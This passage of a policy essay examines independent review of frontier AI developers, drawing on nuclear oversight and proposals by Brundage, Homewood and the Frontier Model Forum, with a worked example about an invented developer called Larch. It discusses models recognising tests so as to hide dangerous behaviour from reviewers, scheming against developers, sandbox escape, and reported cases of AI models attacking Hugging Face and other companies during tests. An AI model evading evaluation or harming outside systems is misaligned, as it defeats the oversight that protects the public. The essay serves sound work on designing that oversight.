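In June 2026 the US government went far beyond a fine when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls, and that the government lifted them at the end of the month. Losing market access can clearly threaten a developer. But a company can't avoid such a penalty by doing well in a review unless it knows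 which findings would trigger it.

The government could use its purchasing as Medicare does and make independent review a condition of selling to federal agencies, but it hasn't. A draft federal contract clause from early 2026 dealt with data ownership, licensing and the use of American AI systems, according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

Insurers put even less pressure on developers. None of the state laws above requires a developer to insure against a catastrophe, so an insurer can't effectively shut a developer down by refusing cover, as NEIL could with a nuclear plant. Insurers would also struggle to price this cover, because they have no record of AI catastrophes and no common rating to use.

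Investors care a lot about whether a company will face a ban or a huge lawsuit, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use framework scores to judge that risk. But an investor who expects high profits from being first may prefer a company that spends less time on reviews. There is no sign yet that a poor review has made it harder for an AI developer to raise money.

### Who would do the reviews

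INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million a year, and it borrows hundreds of peers from its members. METR relies on donations. The METR team that studied Anthropic's research speed spent about 140 person-days on the work, compared with at least 180 for a visit to a single nuclear plant. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site, or at most 18 person-days.

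The reviews may not require many people. If only five companies needed adequacy reviews, a team of six at each, the size of METR's embedded team at Anthropic, would make 30 people. Compliance audits and specialists in areas such as biological weapons and computer security would add to that number. The total would still be much smaller than the staff of INPO, which has to cover about 60 sites.

Finding suitable people is harder. A reviewer needs to understand how developers train and monitor their newest models, and the people who know this best mostly work for those developers. INPO borrows its reviewers from other plants, but an AI developer would be reluctant to let a rival's researchers read its code. Former employees may still own shares, and the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. Regulators might have to decide whether METR's free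 use of the companies' models compromises its independence.

The bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. Developers would not need an adequacy assessment until a year after the government licensed the first verifier with capacity to do the work, which might take a long time. Verifiers could subcontract specialised parts of the work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the state of the market and the verifiers' independence.

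Government could supply some of this expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests models by agreement with several developers. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a spending package then before Congress allowed the center up to $10 million. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the draft published in June would have given it $300 million over three years, an annual rate close to INPO's budget. That much money would help the center compete with developers for staff, but none of the bills that followed the draft had reached the House floor by mid-September.

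### Models that change within weeks

A nuclear reactor runs for decades with the same basic design, so a finding from last year usually still applies. An AI developer may replace its best model several times between annual audits. If the developer is also making two years of progress in one, as METR thought plausible at Anthropic, the audit goes out of date twice as fast.

The Hugging Face breach also shows the limits of reviewing each model at its public release, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. A six-monthly assessment could easily have missed the whole episode too, since only 19 days passed between the first alert and Hugging Face's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use as well as releases, and would require a developer to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. That requirement would have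 helped only if OpenAI's staff had understood in June how serious the alert was.

Rapid change is less of an obstacle to reviewing an AI developer than to reviewing its models. Who can stop an evaluation, and whether staff feel able to do so at night, probably changes more slowly than the models themselves. A reviewer who had asked about this at OpenAI in May might have learned something still useful in July. Developers can also fix some faults within days, while a nuclear plant may have to wait for its next outage.

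Fixed legal limits can go out of date as well. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the government could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, the company would escape the bill's requirements until Congress changed the law.

### Secrets and competition law

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than most organizations that host reviews. A training method that speeds up progress could be worth billions of dollars to a rival developer, while a nuclear plant's maintenance records are of little use to another utility. Publishing the method might also make everyone's models more dangerous. Because these reasons are legitimate, it is harder to tell when a company is using secrecy to hide a bad result.

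Older reviews offer a partial solution. Reviewers of nuclear risk calculations can read proprietary documents on site or on dedicated computers, and the FRONTIER Act would let AI developers impose similar restrictions. A developer that redacted a required public report would have to describe and justify the redactions and send the government a full copy, so an official with the power to act would see the redacted material. This is better than having the reviewer be the only outsider who has seen it, provided the government can protect the files from theft.

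Competition law limits how closely developers can work together. American law generally lets competitors set safety standards, but an agreement to delay products or keep out a smaller company could be illegal even if the companies involved believed it made everyone safer. The White House Accord calls on its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards, but because it is voluntary, it can't exempt them from the law. Smaller companies have some reason to worry about rules that their largest competitors help write.

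A separate review body reduces this problem because it can collect information from each company without passing it to the others. Each developer would then decide for itself how to respond to the body's findings. Copying INPO's private meeting of chief executives, where a weak performer has to explain itself, would be much riskier if the discussion turned to release dates or future products.

### Tests that the model can recognise

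Hospital staff and reactor crews behave better when somebody is watching, but their equipment works the same either way. An AI model can behave differently during a test, as METR warned in its reviews of Anthropic, so a reviewer of an AI developer has to allow for this in the model as well as in the staff.

If a model can recognise tests, reviewers can be much less likely to see its dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks, and reviewers give it 3,000 similar tasks. If it never recognises a test, they have about a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves safely in those, the chance falls to about 26%. Reviewers would need ten times as many tests to bring it back to 95%. If the model recognises every test, adding more won't help, and reviewers will need records of what it does in real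 use.

Reviewers of AI also have some advantages. They can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which nobody can do with a control-room crew. They can often read its written reasoning and a complete record of its actions. A second team can repeat the test on an identical copy under the same conditions.

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation in which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their capabilities. Anthropic's models also hacked three companies during tests. A control-room crew can fail in a simulator without damaging anything, but a more realistic test of an AI model may carry real risk. Before asking a developer for one, a reviewer needs to examine how the developer isolates its tests, who watches them and who can stop them.

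## How a review of an AI developer's safety plan could run

Published designs for reviewing an AI developer differ mainly in how much they require of the company. The most practical, from Homewood and colleagues in May 2025, is for a company that volunteers for a compliance review of its safety framework. It divides the review into six decisions, with three levels of ambition for each.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
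|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and specialists in several fields |
| What they see | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| How they judge | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a full list of controls |
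| What the company discloses | That a review took place | The result publicly, a summary privately to key outsiders | A summary publicly, details privately to key outsiders |
| What a failure delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in more key areas |
| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

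Homewood and colleagues favour the accounting firms because they already conduct compliance reviews and handle secrets for banks and defence clients. These firms know little about frontier AI, so the more ambitious versions add people who do.

The *controls* in the third row are small steps that somebody either took or didn't. A developer might promise to keep its argument for a model's safety accurate after release, which is hard to check as it stands. Homewood and colleagues split such a promise into parts, such as having two named people monitor the argument and a team review the threats every quarter. Reviewers can then test a random selection of controls, but the developer may write the controls itself and choose easy ones.

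Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two levels in a first review. The minimalist level would achieve very little, because reviewers would learn how the company plans to govern itself but not whether it follows that plan, and a failure would have no consequences.

### How sure the reviewers can be

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding review that covers the whole company. They worry that reviewers could assess one part of a company correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. For example, a team might find a public chatbot well controlled while the company's staff use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. A model of that kind was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

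They define four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What reviewers could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model from outside, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Safety documents, samples of training logs, computing records, staff from several teams | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
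| 3, high | Several years | Everything, including the models' internal workings | Very sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their account of what each level misses is especially useful, because readers of a favourable report seldom learn this. At level 1, for example, reviewers take most of the company's statements on trust.

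### What the companies prefer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes three jobs for outsiders in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the developer's own assessments, testing its models by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. To confirm an assessment, outsiders might repeat the tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold, and might also trace the developer's argument from its test results to its decision to release a model.

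The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree most clearly about access. The Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to be free to widen their inquiry as they find problems and, as financial auditors do, to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. Under the Forum's rule, somebody has to decide what is necessary before anyone knows what the reviewers will find, and in practice that would be the company.

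Homewood and colleagues leave publication up to the company, while Brundage and colleagues want the scope, assurance level and conclusions always to be made public. The Forum lists rules for sharing findings among the work still to be done. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that outside testers at the time needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, which is far from what Brundage and colleagues propose.

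The sources divide differently on whether a review should judge a plan's adequacy. Homewood and colleagues deliberately leave adequacy out. Brundage and colleagues would check a company against regulations and the industry's best practice as well as its own promises, but they admit that nobody has yet written detailed enough criteria. The Forum leaves regulatory compliance out of its report, but it encourages outsiders to ask whether a test measures the real danger, which is part of an adequacy review. It says much less about whether outsiders may question how much risk a developer accepts.

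### An invented developer with 60 claims

The following example and its figures are invented. A developer called Larch has a safety plan with 60 checkable claims, and in its self-assessment it rates all 60 as true. Eight reviewers from an independent body come to test that self-assessment, at roughly the second of the four assurance levels.

The reviewers first rank the claims by what could happen if each were false and nobody noticed. They call a claim critical if its failure alone could allow a catastrophe, serious if another safeguard would probably still prevent one, and routine if its failure would have little effect. Larch can comment on the ranking but can't change it.

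| Work | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|
| Reading the plan and self-assessment, ranking the claims | 20 |
| 12 critical claims, all tested, 15 days each | 180 |
| 18 serious claims, 9 tested, 6 days each | 54 |
| 30 routine claims, 6 tested, 1 day each | 6 |
| Interviews and observation not tied to any claim | 30 |
| Drafting, corrections and disputes | 30 |
| Total | 320 |

The ranking matters because the team can test only 27 of the 60 claims at first. If it chose all 27 at random, a false critical claim would have a 55% chance of going untested. The team accepts more risk with the serious and routine claims. If two serious claims are false, nine random checks have a 76% chance of including at least one. If three routine claims are false, six random checks have about a 50% chance of including at least one.

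The reviewers draw both samples after they arrive, so Larch can't prepare for them. If any sampled claim is false, the reviewers test every other claim in its group. This could add as many as 78 days, which Larch has to agree to in advance. Otherwise, a tired team near the end of its budget would have a reason to overlook the first false claim.

The 30 days without a fixed purpose are for problems that no written claim covers. In a report by the US broadcaster NPR, Sydney Von Arx said of a company's employees, "They tell you what you're missing."

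### Evidence for each claim

These are six of Larch's claims, with the evidence the reviewers would look for.

| Claim | Group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can stop any internal AI agent within ten minutes, at any hour | Critical | Unannounced drills, records of past alerts |
| A model in a hacking test can't reach the internet | Critical | A reviewer's own attempt to get out with a harmless program, network records |
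| Every new model takes a pathogen test before staff use it, and gets extra safeguards if it scores above 60% | Critical | Computing records that show every model, matched with test dates, scores and safeguards |
| Training never penalised suspicious reasoning | Critical | Training code and logs, separate interviews with the engineers |
| The safety team hears of each release a week ahead | Serious | Dated messages about several releases |
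| All new staff take a safety course | Routine | Course records for names from the payroll |

Where possible, the reviewers start from records that Larch keeps for other reasons. For example, they can use the computing bill to find models that nobody tested, which wouldn't appear on a list of tested models.

Some critical claims are harder to settle. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four that a developer must be able to make about models that might work against it: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the company would detect the reasoning behind it. Reviewers can disprove the claim about internal use with one example, but they can't prove it without complete records. They therefore need a third verdict, "undetermined", so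 that missing evidence doesn't count in Larch's favour.

At Larch, the reviewers find that ten critical claims are true and one is false. They can't determine whether a model has ever worked against the company internally, because Larch kept records of only 80% of its internal use. One of the nine sampled serious claims is false, so they test the other nine and find one more false claim. All six routine claims are true. The extra work brings the total to 374 reviewer-days, or a little over nine weeks for eight people.

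For comparison, METR spent about 140 person-days studying research speed at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months on four areas of one kind of risk. That is about 500 person-days if all six work full time. Larch's reviewers would therefore be working quickly. At $2,500 per person-day, their work would cost $935,000, close to the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues suggest for moderate assurance.

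### A true claim that leaves the danger in place

Larch's pathogen test has 200 questions about dangerous microbes. The reviewers compare the computing records with the test dates and find that Larch tested every model before anyone used the model. The newest model scored 52%, so Larch added no safeguards. Larch did what its plan required, so the claim passes a compliance review.

A biologist on the team then reads the questions. Most test facts that a good student could find in a textbook, while the harder part of making a weapon is practical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may only reflect general microbiology. The biologist asks outside specialists to try the model on realistic but safe laboratory problems, much as OpenAI has had experts judge how far its models could help a novice. The specialists find that the model helps beginners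 solve problems that normally need years of experience.

The claim therefore fails an adequacy review, because a dangerous model could score below 60% indefinitely. A team of accountants would have passed the claim. The reviewers record a finding against the plan, not the staff who followed it. They recommend that Larch replace the test and, until then, treat the model as if it had scored above the threshold.

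### A disputed finding

The false critical claim is about how quickly staff can stop an agent. When the reviewers ran a drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, staff took 41 minutes instead of the claimed ten. Larch objects that the reviewers' alert carried a low-priority label by mistake.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a company should be able to correct facts and add evidence at set points, and that any remaining disputes should go to arbitration. Larch has ten working days to respond to the draft. The two sides then go to an arbitrator they chose before the review began. She agrees that the label was wrong and orders another unannounced drill, in which staff take 19 minutes. The report keeps the finding with the new figure and includes Larch's objection.

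The arbitrator can rule on facts and redactions but not on the reviewers' opinion of the risk. Otherwise, Larch could appeal every conclusion it disliked. Larch may reject a recommendation if it publicly explains why. In 2025, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's tests of how dangerous an openly available model could become, and OpenAI similarly published which of their suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

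### What Larch and its reviewers publish

Larch's board and senior executives receive the full report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The government agency responsible for AI safety also receives it. Other employees can read a lightly redacted version. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the reviewers that it is fair.

The summary should give results for each group of claims and list the adequacy finding separately, because a single score would be much easier to misread. The reviewers found 32 of 36 tested claims to be true. A score of 89% would sound reassuring even though the 32 include the claim about the useless pathogen test and the other four include the failure to stop an agent in time.

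Readers also need to know how the reviewers worked. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every published evaluation cover the reviewers' identity, scope, methods and access, the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for checking the work. SecureBio says how long it had access to a model and how any shortage of time probably affected its judgement. Larch can ask for redactions to protect trade secrets or keep dangerous details private, but the reviewers can say how much the redactions weaken the evidence.

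### What brings the reviewers back

Homewood and colleagues advise a company to decide before the review which actions a failure would delay. Larch had agreed that if it failed the drill, it would not run agents overnight without staff watching, and that if the reviewers found a critical test inadequate, it would not release a more capable model. Without such an agreement, managers would have to choose between safety and a launch date with the launch a week away. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

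The team returns after 90 days and spends 40 reviewer-days on the findings. It repeats the drill, examines the new pathogen test and checks that Larch now keeps complete records of internal use. It also tests a few of the 24 routine claims it skipped the first time.

Four events would trigger an earlier review: a serious incident, the removal of a safeguard, a rewritten safety plan, and the first internal use of a much more capable model. Brundage and colleagues want a favourable conclusion to lapse automatically when the facts behind it change, though they admit that nobody agrees on how big a change must be to count. Larch and the reviewers therefore set a numerical threshold in advance, such as a new model being able to complete tasks twice as long as its predecessor could.

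### Fixed dates or new models

Larch's reviewers use both a fixed date and triggers, but a developer with less money might have to choose. An annual date assures outsiders that another review is coming. Homewood and colleagues point out that it may also lead staff to behave differently around that date, and that AI can change a lot in a year. When a new model triggers the review, any extra care staff take comes when the risk is greatest. But companies will resist a review that could delay a release, and problems can grow unseen if nothing triggers one for a long time.

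Brundage and colleagues would base the timing of each check on how fast its subject changes. Reviewers would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, look at training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for systems that change daily. INPO similarly combines fixed visits with year-round data.

If a new model triggers the review, waiting for its public release is too late, a point that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes about the Hugging Face breach. A developer that can arrange only one kind of review should probably choose one on a fixed date, because it can put off calling a model "new" more easily than it can put off a scheduled review.

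### Rivals' staff or neutral specialists

Engineers from a rival developer would understand Larch's systems better than almost anyone else. Nuclear operators rely on reviewers from other operators, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only publicly released ones. But a full review would reveal Larch's training methods and release plans to a rival, which could harm Larch and might break competition law.

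Neutral specialists reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they often work for several developers. METR (2026) trains each new staff member individually in confidentiality and tells them not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. Staff should not even say that no company is close to a certain ability, since that would reveal what they had seen at all of them.

Specialists may also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company.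 The large accounting firms that Homewood and colleagues favour could easily have similar ties, since they sell many other services.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people who recently left a developer do narrow technical jobs under a lead reviewer with no stake in the company. That seems better than using a rival's current staff. Rivals could still help by writing the criteria and criticising the test methods without seeing Larch's secrets.

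### Staying or visiting

A reviewer who stays on site sees what happens between the visits other reviewers make, including decisions that nobody writes down. She can also watch a training run while there is still time to change it. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks Anthropic's comparison of its METR team to resident bank examiners works against the company, because banks get larger teams whose members rotate. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

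Reviewers who stay at one site can also come to accept what a newcomer would question. The NRC had inspectors based at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant while acid ate through the reactor lid. Factory auditors reported slightly fewer violations at sites they already knew.

Keeping two resident reviewers would also take about 440 reviewer-days a year, more than the whole of Larch's review and its return visit. If a developer could support both residents and visiting teams, the residents could follow incidents and training runs, then tell each visiting team where to look. The visitors should include people who have never worked with the residents, and should choose part of their sample without asking the residents.
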